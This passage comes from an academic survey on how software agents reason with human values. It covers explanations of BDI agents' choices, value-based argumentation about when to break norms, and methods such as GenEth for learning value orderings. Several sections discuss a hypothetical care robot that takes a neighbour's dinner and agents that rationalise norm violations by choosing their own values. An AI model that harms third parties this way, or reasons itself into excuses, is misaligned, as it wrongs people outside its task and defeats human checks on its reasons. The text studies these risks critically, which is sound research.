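Cranefield and colleagues hoped that values would let an agent explain very different decisions in similar terms, but they left the explanations to future work. Three of them, including Winikoff, took this up with Galina Sidorenko in *Why Bad Coffee?*. The paper starts from the psychologist Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their own behaviour. People give as reasons their beliefs, their desires and what Malle calls valuings.

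Their example is Jo, an academic who is visiting another university and needs coffee:

| Source | Quality | Cost | Possible only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | bad | none | a staff card is available |
| Ann's office | good | none | Ann is in |
| Shop | very good | high | Jo has money |

The third feature is distance from Jo's starting point. Jo cares most about quality, and less about saving money and walking a short way. The agent has to know which option it prefers in the circumstances, but it doesn't need to score how much a cup of coffee promotes hedonism. Winikoff and colleagues later used valuings in the same way for the agent that decides whether to buy a train ticket.

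Using valuings avoids much of the work of value grounding, since "bad", "free" and "far away" are easier to establish than +10 for health. But somebody still has to specify the preferences, which can vary with the situation. Jo's preference between the office and the shop, for example, depends on how much money he has and how far away each one is. Valuings also omit any consideration the designer didn't include. For example, "free" applies to a stolen meal as well as to the kitchen's coffee.

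### How the agent explains a choice

When someone asks why the agent took a step, the program goes back through the goal-plan tree. At each branch that could have influenced the step, it collects the condition that made the chosen option possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preference for the chosen option over any others available. If Jo goes to the shop while Ann is out, the explanation is that he had money, Ann was not in her office, and he prefers very good, expensive coffee to bad, free coffee.

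The program can add to the explanation the goal the step served and any later step it made possible. For example, Jo paid at the shop because he had to pay before he could get the coffee. The program also reports failed attempts, so if Jo had gone to Ann's office first and found that she had just left, the explanation would include that. The time needed to find the reasons grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. A second program turns the reasons into English.

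The same approach would suit the care robot. In the printed state, the frozen meal scores higher than toast because its 2,000-point advantage in health outweighs its disadvantages of 288 points in wealth and 625 in sustainability. The robot could fairly summarize this as "It is much healthier, though it costs a little more", which most users would find more helpful than the totals.

### What people think of the explanations

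In a first survey, 109 people recruited online read about Jo's choice and ranked five explanations of it. The two highest-ranked explanations both contained valuings. One combined a valuing with a belief, for instance that this was the best coffee available and that Jo had no money. The other compared the coffee with the alternatives, for instance as better than the kitchen's and cheaper than the shop's. Explanations that gave only beliefs, or beliefs and a goal, ranked lower. The statement that this was the best coffee available also ranked lower on its own, except among participants who had seen Jo go to the shop, where it was literally true.

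A second survey used a phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket home. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked 74 people to rank five explanations built from different ingredients, and estimated how each ingredient changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation:

| Ingredient | Example | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
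| Valuing | the bus is the fastest available way home | +1,002% |
| Belief | no bicycle was available | +127% |
| Desire | the assistant wanted the user to catch the bus | +72% |
| Link to a later step | the user needs a ticket to board | −69% |

An increase of 1,002% means the odds were about eleven times as high. The exact figure deserves little weight, because it rests on five wordings of one event and many of the participants were students. Only the longest explanation contained a link, so people may have disliked its length rather than the link. Still, in both surveys, people wanted to hear why an option was better than the others. The explanation people liked most in the second survey gave only beliefs and valuings.

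Neither survey included a group that received no explanation. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) included one while testing a shorter kind of explanation. People often ask why an agent did one thing instead of another, and a contrastive explanation gives only the reasons relevant to that alternative. If someone asks why Jo fetched his own staff card, the full explanation has six parts, including Ann's absence and his preference for the kitchen over the shop. If they ask why he did not borrow a colleague's card instead, only two parts remain, which are that he had his own card and that he preferred to use it. In 1,000 randomly generated goal-plan trees, the full explanations grew to about 25 parts, while the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one had more than about ten.

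Winikoff then showed people a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, each in three situations. One group received full explanations, another contrastive ones and a third none. He removed people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of 161 responses. On a five-point scale, the median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the figures were 3.67 and 3.17.

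Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who had read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read no explanation. Winikoff suspects that the explanations were too long or too complex. People also did not consistently prefer the contrastive explanations. When the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, the contrastive explanation covered why it had not tossed the pancake, which may not have been what participants wanted to know. It left out that the pancake was ready to turn.

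Lower confidence is not always a bad result. These studies all measured whether people liked an explanation, trusted the system or felt they understood it. None tested whether an explanation helped people notice a bad decision, which matters more for moral purposes. If the care robot took the neighbour's dinner, it could truthfully explain that the meal was free and just as healthy as a bought one. The explanation would be short and contain the valuings that people ask for, but the user should trust the robot less after hearing it.

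## How can an agent reason from values to keep or break a norm?

The care robot can explain why it took the neighbour's dinner, but it never considers the case against taking it. In value-based argumentation, an agent collects arguments for and against an action, links each to the value it promotes, and uses its ranking of those values to decide which arguments prevail. Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist who works on legal reasoning, formalised the method. He and Sanjay Modgil later argued that agents need this kind of reasoning to judge when to break a norm.

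### When an attack succeeds

In many disagreements about what to do, neither side can prove the other wrong. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* therefore treats argument as persuasion, following the legal philosopher Chaim Perelman. Whether an argument persuades people depends on their values, so Bench-Capon represents an audience as a ranking of values. The audience may be a person, a court or the agent itself.

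A value-based argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a set of values, and the value that each argument promotes. Not every attack succeeds. Argument A defeats argument B for an audience if:

```
A attacks B, and the audience does not rank B's value above A's value
```

Suppose one person argues for driving to work because it is fast, and another objects that driving pollutes the air. The objection defeats the argument for an audience that ranks clean air above speed, but fails for one that ranks speed higher. If an argument and an objection to it appeal to the same value, the objection succeeds for every audience.

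The agent then accepts the largest set of arguments in which no member defeats another and every outside argument that defeats a member is itself defeated by some member. Each ranking of the values gives exactly one such set, unless arguments that all appeal to the same value attack one another in a circle.

### Adding values to a BDI agent

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2005), in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, added values to the beliefs of a BDI agent. For each goal, the agent records how far achieving it promotes or demotes a value, on a scale from −1 to 1. The values give the agent's reasons for having its goals, and a standard BDI agent does not represent those reasons. The agent chooses an action in three steps.

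1. It looks in its plan library for an action and builds an argument for it: in this situation, do this, because it leads to a situation that achieves a certain goal and so promotes a certain value. It may assume any precondition that it does not know to be false.
2. It tests the argument with eleven critical questions. For example, are the facts right? Is there another way to achieve the goal? Does the action have a side effect that demotes some other value? Each question that finds a weakness produces a counterargument.
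3. It puts all the arguments into a framework and applies its ranking of values. The arguments it accepts become its intentions.

Atkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a case from legal philosophy. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla keeps insulin in her house, but Hal has no permission to go in. These are the main arguments:

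| | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hal should break in and take insulin, so that he survives. | life | |
| 2 | Hal should not take it, because it belongs to Carla. | property | 1 |
| 3 | Hal should not take it, because Carla could run out and die. | life | 1 |
| 4 | Carla has plenty and will not run out. | truth | 3 |
| 5 | Hal should replace the insulin afterwards. | property | 2 |

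Argument 4 states a fact. Atkinson and colleagues give such arguments the value "truth" and make every audience rank it highest, because nobody can choose the facts. Argument 4 therefore defeats argument 3. Without argument 5, the ranking of life and property would decide whether Hal may take the insulin. But argument 5 appeals to property, as argument 2 does, so it defeats argument 2 for every audience, however it ranks the two values. Hal may take the insulin but must replace it, so he breaks the norm against theft in a way that still respects Carla's property.

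The example also has a flaw. Suppose nobody has thought of argument 5 and the audience ranks life above property. Argument 2 fails to defeat argument 1, but nothing defeats argument 2, so the agent accepts both. Since accepted arguments become intentions, it intends both to take the insulin and to leave it alone. Amgoud and Vesic raise a general objection of this kind in *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2009). They show that three methods, including Bench-Capon's, can give unintended results, and they require that accepted arguments never conflict. Bench-Capon and Atkinson, in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, consider that requirement inappropriate for many common arguments. Their view is reasonable when people are weighing reasons, since Hal can take the insulin and still grant that Carla has a claim to it. But an agent cannot carry out two incompatible intentions.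 Atkinson and colleagues mention in a footnote that argument 1 could also attack argument 2. An audience that ranks life first would then accept only argument 1.

### Transition systems with values

A driver's choice, unlike Hal's, usually depends on what others do at the same moment, so Bench-Capon and his co-authors use a transition system labelled with values. This is a map of the possible situations, with arrows from each situation to those that can follow it. Each arrow stands for a joint action, the combination of what all the agents do at the same time, whether or not they are cooperating. The labels show which values each arrow promotes or demotes.

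Formally, the system consists of the following:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *Q*, *q0* | the possible states, and the initial one |
| *Ag*, *Ac1* ... *Acn* | the agents, and the actions available to each |
| *ρ(a)* | the states in which an agent can perform action *a* |
| *τ(q, j)* | the state that results from joint action *j* in state *q* |
| *Φ*, *π(q)* | the basic facts, and those that are true in state *q* |
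| *V* | the values |
| *δ(q, q′, v)* | whether moving from *q* to *q′* promotes (+), demotes (−) or does not affect (=) value *v* |

The agent derives its arguments from the labels. It has a reason to do its part of a joint action if that action's arrow promotes a value, and a reason not to if the arrow demotes one. It can also look one move ahead and argue for an action that makes it possible to promote a value then.

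### Why barriers and fixed rules fail

In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) use these tools to argue that an agent in an open environment must be able to reason about what its norms are for. They criticize the two usual ways of making software agents obey norms, regimentation and fixed rules (often with sanctions).

Their example of regimentation comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's discussion of a rule against vehicles in a park. To keep visitors safe, the park's managers put up bollards, and one can prove that no vehicle will get in. Then a visitor has a heart attack in the park, and the bollards stop the ambulance. The proof was correct, but it covered only the situations in the designer's model.

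A written rule leaves the ambulance physically able to enter, but an agent that always follows the rule will still stay out. A fine makes this worse because it also discourages justified violations. The authorities could waive the fine, but only if they agree that the violation was justified, as Bench-Capon and Modgil point out in *When and How to Violate Norms*. Authorities often do not agree, as Gandhi and Mandela found.

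Bench-Capon and Modgil want to keep norms. They follow the moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought that people reason hard about an important case and then store the conclusion as a simple principle, so they don't have to repeat the work. When a new case doesn't fit the principle, they have to return to the reasons behind it, and can then store the answer as an exception. In *Norms and Extended Argumentation Frameworks* (2019), Bench-Capon and Modgil represented exceptions by letting an argument attack an attack. In the park, for example, "this is an emergency" could block the rule's attack on letting the ambulance in, while leaving the rule in place for other vehicles.

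### A parked car on the left

Bench-Capon and Modgil's main example is the British law that drivers must keep to the left, which protects both safety and progress. Drivers break it on almost every journey, for instance to get past a parked car. An agent has to decide when and how to break the law.

The model describes a situation with four digits. They record whether there is an obstruction, whether a car is coming the other way and can stop, whether the agent's own car can stop safely, and whether there has been a collision. In state 2100, a stationary obstacle blocks the lane, an oncoming car could stop safely, the agent's car could too, and nobody has crashed. Each car can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. Their effects fall into seven groups:

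| Agent's car | Oncoming car | Values demoted |
|---|---|---|
| continues or slows | any action | agent's progress and safety |
| stops | any action | agent's progress |
| changes lane | continues or slows | progress and safety of both |
| changes lane | stops | other driver's progress |
| changes lane | changes lane | other driver's progress and safety |
| changes lane | mounts the pavement | possibly pedestrians' safety |
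| mounts the pavement | any action | possibly pedestrians' safety |

If the agent obeys the law, the best it can do is stop and lose progress. Changing lane avoids this loss if the oncoming car stops, but causes a head-on collision if that car continues. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that a sufficiently reckless driver would change lane and hope, assuming that the other driver is less reckless. They consider this assumption normally acceptable, but it is false if both cars run the same program.

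They also suggest that the agent could calculate expected values. A simple version of this calculation shows how much depends on whose progress the agent cares about. Let a delay cost either driver 1, let a collision cost each driver a further *c*, and let *p* be the probability that the oncoming car stops. If it does not stop, the cars collide. Counting both drivers equally, the expected costs are:

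```
stop:          1
change lane:   p × 1 + (1 − p) × (2 + 2c)
```

Changing lane does more total harm than staying in lane whenever there is any chance of a collision, because even a safe lane change only passes the delay to the other driver. A selfish agent, counting only harm to itself, would change lane whenever (1 − *p*) × (1 + *c*) is below 1, where 1 − *p* is the chance of a collision and a collision is *c* times as bad as a delay. If *c* is 999, the agent would accept a collision risk of just under one in a thousand.

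Now suppose there is no oncoming car, which is state 2000:

| Agent's car | Values demoted |
|---|---|
| continues or slows | agent's progress and safety |
| stops | agent's progress |
| changes lane | none |
| mounts the pavement | possibly pedestrians' safety |

The agent should break the law by changing lane, not by mounting the pavement, however unlikely it is that anyone is walking there. This answer does not depend on how the agent ranks safety and progress, because changing lane demotes neither. If a car is coming, the agent can stop, let it pass and then change lane. Looking one move ahead gives the agent an argument for stopping, because stopping makes safe progress possible on the next move.

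### The ant and the grasshopper

An agent can also use the method to work out why a norm exists. Bench-Capon and Modgil use Aesop's fable of the ant that works all summer and the grasshopper that plays. In their model, each creature chooses in summer whether to work or play. Work is unpleasant but produces enough food for a winter feast. A creature that played has no food in winter and dies unless a worker gives up some of its surplus. The values are each creature's life and pleasure.

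The agent has two arguments for playing: play is pleasant, and work is not. But work makes the feast possible, and play risks the player's life, since a player survives only if the other creature has worked and is willing to share. Anyone who values life above pleasure and is not a gambler will therefore work. Everyone would die if everyone played, and together these arguments justify a norm that forbids play. Bench-Capon adds in *Value-Based Reasoning and Norms* that the three main types of ethical theory, which judge actions by consequences, duty or virtue, all support this norm.

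The norm will collapse if players can rely on workers to feed them, so the society needs another norm that forbids giving them food. This second norm is harder to justify, because an ant that refuses to share food so that it can enjoy its feast is selfishly ranking its own pleasure above the grasshopper's life. Bench-Capon and Modgil therefore add justice as a value and rank it above the grasshopper's life. A society that ranks mercy above justice would reach a different norm, such as feeding a player the first time but never again. The biblical parable of the Prodigal Son, in which a father takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance, suggests such a ranking.

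The values that lead an agent to keep a norm can also justify breaking it. Suppose the ant has promised to pay the grasshopper in food for singing all summer, and then the harvest fails. If the ant pays, it will starve; otherwise the grasshopper will. Bench-Capon and Modgil think either choice is defensible, depending on how the ant ranks justice and its own life. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, study agents that rank values differently but must reach a collective view.

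### One value at a time, without degrees

An arrow in a transition system can be labelled with several values, but Bench-Capon and Modgil compare options only by the most preferred value on each. Suppose an agent that ranks its own safety first is choosing between hitting a parked car and hitting an oncoming car. Both options demote its safety, so they count as equally bad, even though the head-on collision also injures someone else.

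The labels also leave out degrees, so a small risk and a certain crash both count as demoting safety. If the designer labels every small risk as a demotion, an agent that puts safety first will never overtake a cyclist. If small risks are labelled neutral instead, the agent ignores them. Atkinson and colleagues' BDI agent records degrees, but the published conditions for its attacks check only whether a degree is positive or negative.

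This matters even for the ambulance. The argument for letting it in is that the patient needs help, and the argument against is that vehicles endanger people in the park. Both appeal to the safety of park users, so if each attacks the other, both attacks succeed and no ranking of values can decide between them. Most people would let the ambulance in because the patient is in grave danger and a careful driver puts others at little risk, which is a judgement of degree. A designer could instead separate "life" from "safety", or add the fact that the ambulance will drive slowly, but the designer would then have supplied the distinction that settles the case.

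Researchers have proposed extensions. *Preference based argumentation arguments supporting multiple values* lets one argument promote several values. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* (2023) also adds degrees, by giving each argument a strength:

```
strength of an argument = Σ (degree to which it promotes v) × (importance of v)
```

The sum runs over all values *v*, and an attack fails if the attacked argument is stronger. If admitting the ambulance promotes safety to degree 0.9 and keeping it out does so only to degree 0.1, the ambulance gets in, however important safety is. But this is a weighted sum like the care robot's, so enough small benefits can again outweigh a serious wrong.

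The formula came from four experiments on whether ordinary people judge arguments as the method predicts. In one of them, 64 Argentine students considered a version of the insulin case. Across the experiments, people accepted arguments according to how important they found the values, regardless of which arguments they thought attacked or defeated others. They also often saw one argument as promoting several values with different strengths. These results support adding degrees to the method, but they do not refute it because, as the researchers point out, human reasoning is not a standard of correct reasoning. The results also suggest that people may not follow an agent's explanation if it relies on which argument defeated which.

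### Events missing from the model

The ambulance example shows fixed rules failing when something happens that nobody foresaw. But designers also build the transition system, and if it has no state in which a visitor collapses, the agent has no argument for letting the ambulance in. A designer who had thought of that state could just as easily have written an exception for ambulances into the rule.

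Reasoning from values still helps when the designer has foreseen the relevant features but not every combination of them. The traffic model has three kinds of obstruction, three kinds of oncoming traffic and two conditions of the agent's own car, which makes 18 situations before any collision. A designer writing exceptions would have to consider each one, while the agent can work out what to do from the effects of its actions on five values.

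A defender could reply that the agent need not keep the same model. Bench-Capon and Modgil describe practical reasoning in three stages: the agent builds a transition system for the particular problem, decides what to believe about the current state and what others will do, and then chooses an action. An agent that noticed the collapsed visitor could add the missing state. It would need to know that the person is ill, that an ambulance would help and that the bollards are in the way. Such general knowledge is easier to supply than a list of every possible emergency. But the agent would also have to label the new arrows with values, which again requires value grounding, and Bench-Capon and Modgil built both of their models by hand.

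Bench-Capon (2019), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, accepts that the agent's model will probably be incomplete and may be wrong. Suppose the grasshopper has a gun. An ant that reasons from the original model will refuse to give her food and get shot. People adapt when they see a gun, but Bench-Capon thinks this is far harder to build into software. His solution is to let other agents contribute arguments. The grasshopper can tell the ant that it will die if it refuses, and an ambulance crew could tell a park gate about the patient.

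This makes the agent less dependent on its designer's foresight, but exposes it to lies and threats. The grasshopper may be bluffing, and anyone who wants to drive through the park could claim to have a patient. The agent must therefore judge how far to trust each source, and Bench-Capon concedes that the agent's judgements of probability and risk may not be very reliable. A language model could supply states and arguments that the designer left out, but the agent would still have to decide whether to believe them.

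Bench-Capon recommends fixed rules for small, predictable systems, such as an electronic marketplace where the designer can foresee every situation. An agent in such a system never needs to break the rules, and fixed rules are the simplest to build.

### Agents that excuse themselves

An agent that can justify breaking a norm can also make excuses for breaking one. Bench-Capon notes Hare's later worry that people under stress "cook" their moral reasoning to suit themselves, and replies that artificial agents should not be vulnerable to stress. That answers only part of the worry, because an agent's reasoning can be biased without stress. A car manufacturer whose customers want short journeys has an incentive to make its cars rank progress highly. The experiments on people's judgements found that a bias towards a conclusion changed how important people thought the values were. An agent that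 learned its ranking from such judgements could learn the bias too.

Choosing which values to name leaves even more room for excuses than ranking them. When the ant refuses to give food for the sake of its own pleasure, Bench-Capon and Modgil call the choice selfish. Once they add justice as a value, the ant can defend the same refusal as just. They have a serious reason for adding it, since norms tend to collapse without punishment. But an agent that could add its own values could make almost any choice sound respectable.

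The method provides one safeguard by making the agent's reasons explicit. Bench-Capon's example is a chess program that accepts a draw when its team needs a win, because it would lose against best play if it played on. A rule-following program could explain the draw only by citing its rules, while a value-based program's arguments would show that it put its own record above the team's need. Bench-Capon counts an agent as selfish if it prefers its own less basic needs to someone else's more basic ones, and people could check its stated preferences for selfishness. The check works only if the agent reports the facts and labels its values honestly.

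Breaking a norm also has a drawback even when the reasons are good. Drivers rely on others keeping to their side of the road, and each car that departs from the rule on its own judgement makes the others' predictions a little less reliable. Bench-Capon points out that without norms, an agent would have to reproduce the reasoning of everyone around it.

A designer could limit both problems by letting the agent break a norm only when the argument for doing so wins under every ranking of the values. Changing lane on an empty road passes this test, and so does taking Carla's insulin and replacing it. When an action fails the test, as gambling on the oncoming driver and breaking the promise to the grasshopper do, the agent would obey the norm or ask someone. But the test covers only the values the designer has listed. The care robot has no value that concerns the neighbour, so its theft of the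 dinner would pass.

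## How much must an agent know about human values, and how can it learn it?

The care robot takes the neighbour's dinner because its designer left the neighbour's property off the list of values. Adding property to the list would not stop the theft on its own. The robot would also need to know that taking the meal violates property, and that this matters more than saving a little money. An agent's knowledge of values therefore has three parts:

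- the list of values that matter in its domain
- the value grounding, which determines how far each action or state promotes each value
- the value ordering, which ranks or weights the values by importance

A full model of human values would contain all three parts for every person and situation, but an agent that chooses among a few plans needs much less.

### What each method needs to know

An agent cannot act on the name of a value alone. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), a study of language-model agents that operate websites, contrasts values with preferences. A preference such as "vegan options" corresponds directly to something the agent can click, whereas several different actions could count as frugal. Grounding closes this gap, and the methods covered so far differ in how much of it they require:

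| Method | List | Grounding | Ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms with priorities | none | none | priorities among norms and goals |
| Valuings, as in the train ticket example | features such as cost and speed | which features each plan has | preferences between features |
| Value-based argumentation | named values | whether an action promotes or demotes each value | a ranking |
| Weighted values, as in the care robot | named values, with targets and current states | a number for each step of each plan | a weight for each value |

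The decision itself also affects how much the agent must know. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability. Efficiency is the negative of travel time, and sustainability is the negative of fuel use:

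| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (2 × efficiency + sustainability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway, although it is slower, because it saves so much fuel. The driver would choose differently only if efficiency mattered more than about 2.7 times as much as sustainability. A designer who knew only that efficiency was somewhat more important than sustainability would probably build an agent that chose the right route, just as rough weights were enough for the care robot's first meal. If one route were both faster and cleaner, the agent could choose it without any weights.

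However, the effect of the weights depends on the grounding. Suppose the designer measures time in units half as long, which doubles the efficiency figures. With the same weights, the totals become −9.2 for the city centre and −9.6 for the highway, so the agent takes the other route. Knowing that a user considers efficiency twice as important is therefore not enough for the agent to choose a route.

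### A review of 57 papers

In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined how researchers give agents knowledge of human values. They searched three digital libraries and two workshops for papers published since 2000, and selected 57 of the 399 they found.

Many of the papers never define "value". Those that do mostly agree on something like "abstract principles that guide behaviour". Several refer to Schwartz's theory, but many of these use only some of his ten values. Morgan and Wyner name only two papers that use all ten and the relations between them. A model that includes benevolence but leaves out power, for example, cannot represent the conflict between the two.

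Only four papers leave values implicit. In one, a program allocates school places in a way meant to improve educational equality. It reasons about facts such as whether a pupil has a disability, but it has no representation of equality itself. The designers worked out what equality means in terms of such facts and built the result into the program. Most of the other papers (36) represent each value as a named object. Twelve use functions that take a state or action and return a number for how well it serves a value, and four use numerical representations. A few papers fall into more than one group. Some papers rank the values completely, while others leave some pairs unranked.

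The most common limitation is complexity, since comparing every possible outcome on every value may take too long for an agent that has to act in real time. The next most common is generalisability, because researchers often test a method on one application or a small invented example, as Cranefield and colleagues did with the care robot. Morgan and Wyner also find that the connection between values and goals is often unclear, as is the status of preferences. For example, someone who prefers apples to oranges may do so because they care about taste, and a program that stores only that preference leaves out the value behind it.

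The review covers only part of the field, because its search terms centred on "value-based reasoning" and 16 of the reviewed papers came from a single workshop. Still, it suggests that researchers have worked more on how agents use values than on where agents get their knowledge of those values.

### Orderings from court cases and stories

Bench-Capon and Modgil look for acceptable orderings of values in a society's legal decisions. When a judge decides a hard case, the decision often reveals which value the judge put first. A program called AGATHA builds a theory that explains a set of cases and includes an ordering of values, then revises it until it finds the best explanation it can. Another method starts from the arguments a judge accepted and searches for the value rankings under which an audience would accept them all.

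The insulin case shows that such a search may not recover a court's ranking of values if the court chooses a sensible compromise. If the court rules that Hal may take Carla's insulin and owes her nothing, it must have ranked life above property. But a ruling that he may take the insulin and must replace it fits either ranking, because replacing it answers the objection about property. The search can also be slow. Morgan and Wyner cite a proof that deciding whether any ranking makes an argument acceptable is NP-hard, even for quite restricted sets of arguments.

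Fables and parables are easier to interpret because they are meant to recommend particular choices. But the fable of the ant and the parable of the Prodigal Son rank justice and mercy differently, so someone still has to choose which stories the agent learns from.

Bench-Capon and Modgil decided against data mining because they are interested in exceptional cases, while a norm that a program extracts from thousands of cases gets its authority from the number of cases. In law, a single decision by a high enough court can establish an exception. Courts also change their minds, and Bench-Capon and Modgil quote a US Supreme Court justice's remark that precedent sometimes gives way to changing values.

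This approach assumes that the moral ordering is compatible with the legal one, which was false in slaveholding societies. It also provides only the ordering, so someone must already have listed the values and decided which ones each argument promotes.

Bench-Capon and Modgil do not insist on choosing one value ordering when several fit all the decisions. They think morality may determine only part of the ordering. When there is plenty of food, it is wrong for the ant to refuse to pay the grasshopper for songs the ant requested, but morality may not settle what the ant should do when the harvest fails. Giving every agent the same complete ordering would impose the designer's view, and some diversity may be useful.

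### Principles from ethicists' judgements

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, obtain all three parts from ethicists, one narrow domain at a time. In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015), they start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's idea of a prima facie duty, which is binding unless another duty overrides it. Ross gave no general rule for when one duty overrides another, so the Andersons derive one from cases on which ethicists agree.

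Their representation has four levels:

1. Each ethically relevant feature, such as harm, gives rise to a duty to minimise or maximise it.
2. An action is a list of whole numbers, one per duty. Positive numbers mean that the action satisfies the duty, and negative numbers mean that it violates it.
3. A case compares two actions. It consists of the better action's numbers minus the worse action's numbers.
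4. A principle is a set of clauses, each with a minimum difference for every duty.

```
a is preferable to b if, for at least one clause,
    (duty 1 of a) − (duty 1 of b)  ≥  minimum 1
and (duty 2 of a) − (duty 2 of b)  ≥  minimum 2
and so on for every duty
```

A program called GenEth learns the clauses. It starts with minimums so low that any action counts as preferable to any other, then raises them until the principle gives the ethicists' verdict in every case and never also gives the opposite one. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction, and the ethicists must add a feature that distinguishes the cases or record an existing feature on a finer scale.

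In one example, a car can take control from its driver. It should do so if the driver is speeding for no reason, but not if the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. From these two cases and four others, GenEth learned that enforcing the speed limit justifies taking control unless doing so makes harm to people much more likely.

Six cases leave large gaps in the principle. Another clause makes an action preferable whenever it keeps the car in its lane better than the alternative, however much harm that causes. Suppose the driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian. The car should take control and steer back under this clause, but leave the driver alone under the clause on preventing harm. Each action counts as preferable to the other, so the principle gives the car no reason to spare the pedestrian. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases do not cover everything such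 a car might do. Adding the pedestrian case would force GenEth to tighten the lane clause, but a person must first think of that case.

They also tested the learned principles against the judgments of five ethicists, who each answered 28 questions from four domains. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers (88%), and no question had a majority against it. However, about 60% of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from, and one of the ethicists worked on the project and agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112 (85%). The most disputed domain concerned whether a health worker should try again to persuade a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists have reached no consensus.

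### The eldercare robot

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) formalised the approach for a robot that helps an elderly person. The robot has ten yes-or-no perceptions, six possible actions, seven duties and a principle with ten clauses. Its value grounding is a decision tree, learned from an ethicist's examples, that takes the perceptions and returns the numbers for each action.

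In their example, the robot's battery is full and it has reminded the patient to take a medication, but the patient has refused. Four of the actions have these numbers (the three duties not shown are all at zero):

| Action | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy | Stay ready for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Notify the overseer | 1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
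| Return to waiting for tasks | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Charge the battery | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot warns the patient. Warning differs from notifying only in violating autonomy less. Compared with waiting for tasks, warning is better by 2 on preventing harm, worse by 2 on doing good and worse by 1 on autonomy. Warning satisfies one clause, which requires an improvement of at least 1 in preventing harm, allows a loss of up to 2 in doing good and sets no effective limit on the loss of autonomy. Other clauses protect autonomy, for example when two actions are equally harmful. The duties therefore have neither fixed weights nor a fixed order of priority.

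Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, built such a robot in simulation and as a physical machine. In an earlier prototype, an overseer entered how much harm missing a medication could do and how many hours the harm would take to occur, and the robot raised the relevant numbers as time passed. Such a robot can accept a patient's first refusal and later call a nurse without any change to its principle. Some apparent changes in priorities are changes in the facts, which the grounding can handle.

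### Weights from comparisons and behaviour

Ethicists' time is scarce, and their verdicts do not reveal how a particular user ranks values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues try to learn both the grounding and each person's weights from examples. They assume that someone has already listed the values. In their model, every step an agent takes earns a separate reward for each value, and a sequence of steps has a total for each:

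```
alignment with value v  =  sum of the rewards for v over all steps
value system            =  w1 × alignment with v1 + ... + wm × alignment with vm
```

Everyone shares the rewards, which make up the grounding, but each person has their own weights. The rewards are named after values, so an agent can cite them in an explanation. It could not do this with the unlabelled reward functions that Arnold and colleagues criticised. The model represents a norm only through its effects, such as the chance that someone will punish a violation.

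The program learns the grounding from comparisons. For each value, an expert looks at two sequences and indicates how much better one of them serves it, on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
comparison = exp(alignment of first) / (exp(alignment of first) + exp(alignment of second))
```

For sustainability, comparing the highway with the city centre gives a value of about 0.69, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Comparisons provide information that behaviour alone does not. If someone always chooses option *a* over *b* and *c*, an observer learns nothing about how *b* compares with *c*.

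For the weights, the program does rely on behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both stages in two simulations. In the first, a firefighter balances professionalism, which means following good practice, against proximity, which means saving lives at all costs. In the second, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network. The researchers then checked how often the learned model preferred the same sequence as the true one in 1,000 random pairs:

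| | Firefighters | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Values | professionalism, proximity | sustainability, comfort, efficiency |
| Size | 1,200 states | 714 road segments |
| Comparisons used for learning | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Accuracy with learned grounding and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy with learned grounding and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |

These figures show that the method can recover a value system of the kind it assumes, but not that people have such value systems. The simulated agents chose only by a weighted sum of the listed values, though the firefighters' choices were partly random. The comparisons were precise, and the program had access to the agents' complete decision rules when it learned the weights. Real experts would not make thousands of exact comparisons, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest using simple rating scales instead. They have yet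 to test the method on real sequences of decisions.

A language model might reduce the work. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026) uses one to estimate how far an agent's behaviour promotes each value, and compares its estimates with the judgements of 13 people. A group this small can provide only a first check, especially for values on which people disagree.

### Several orderings, several groups

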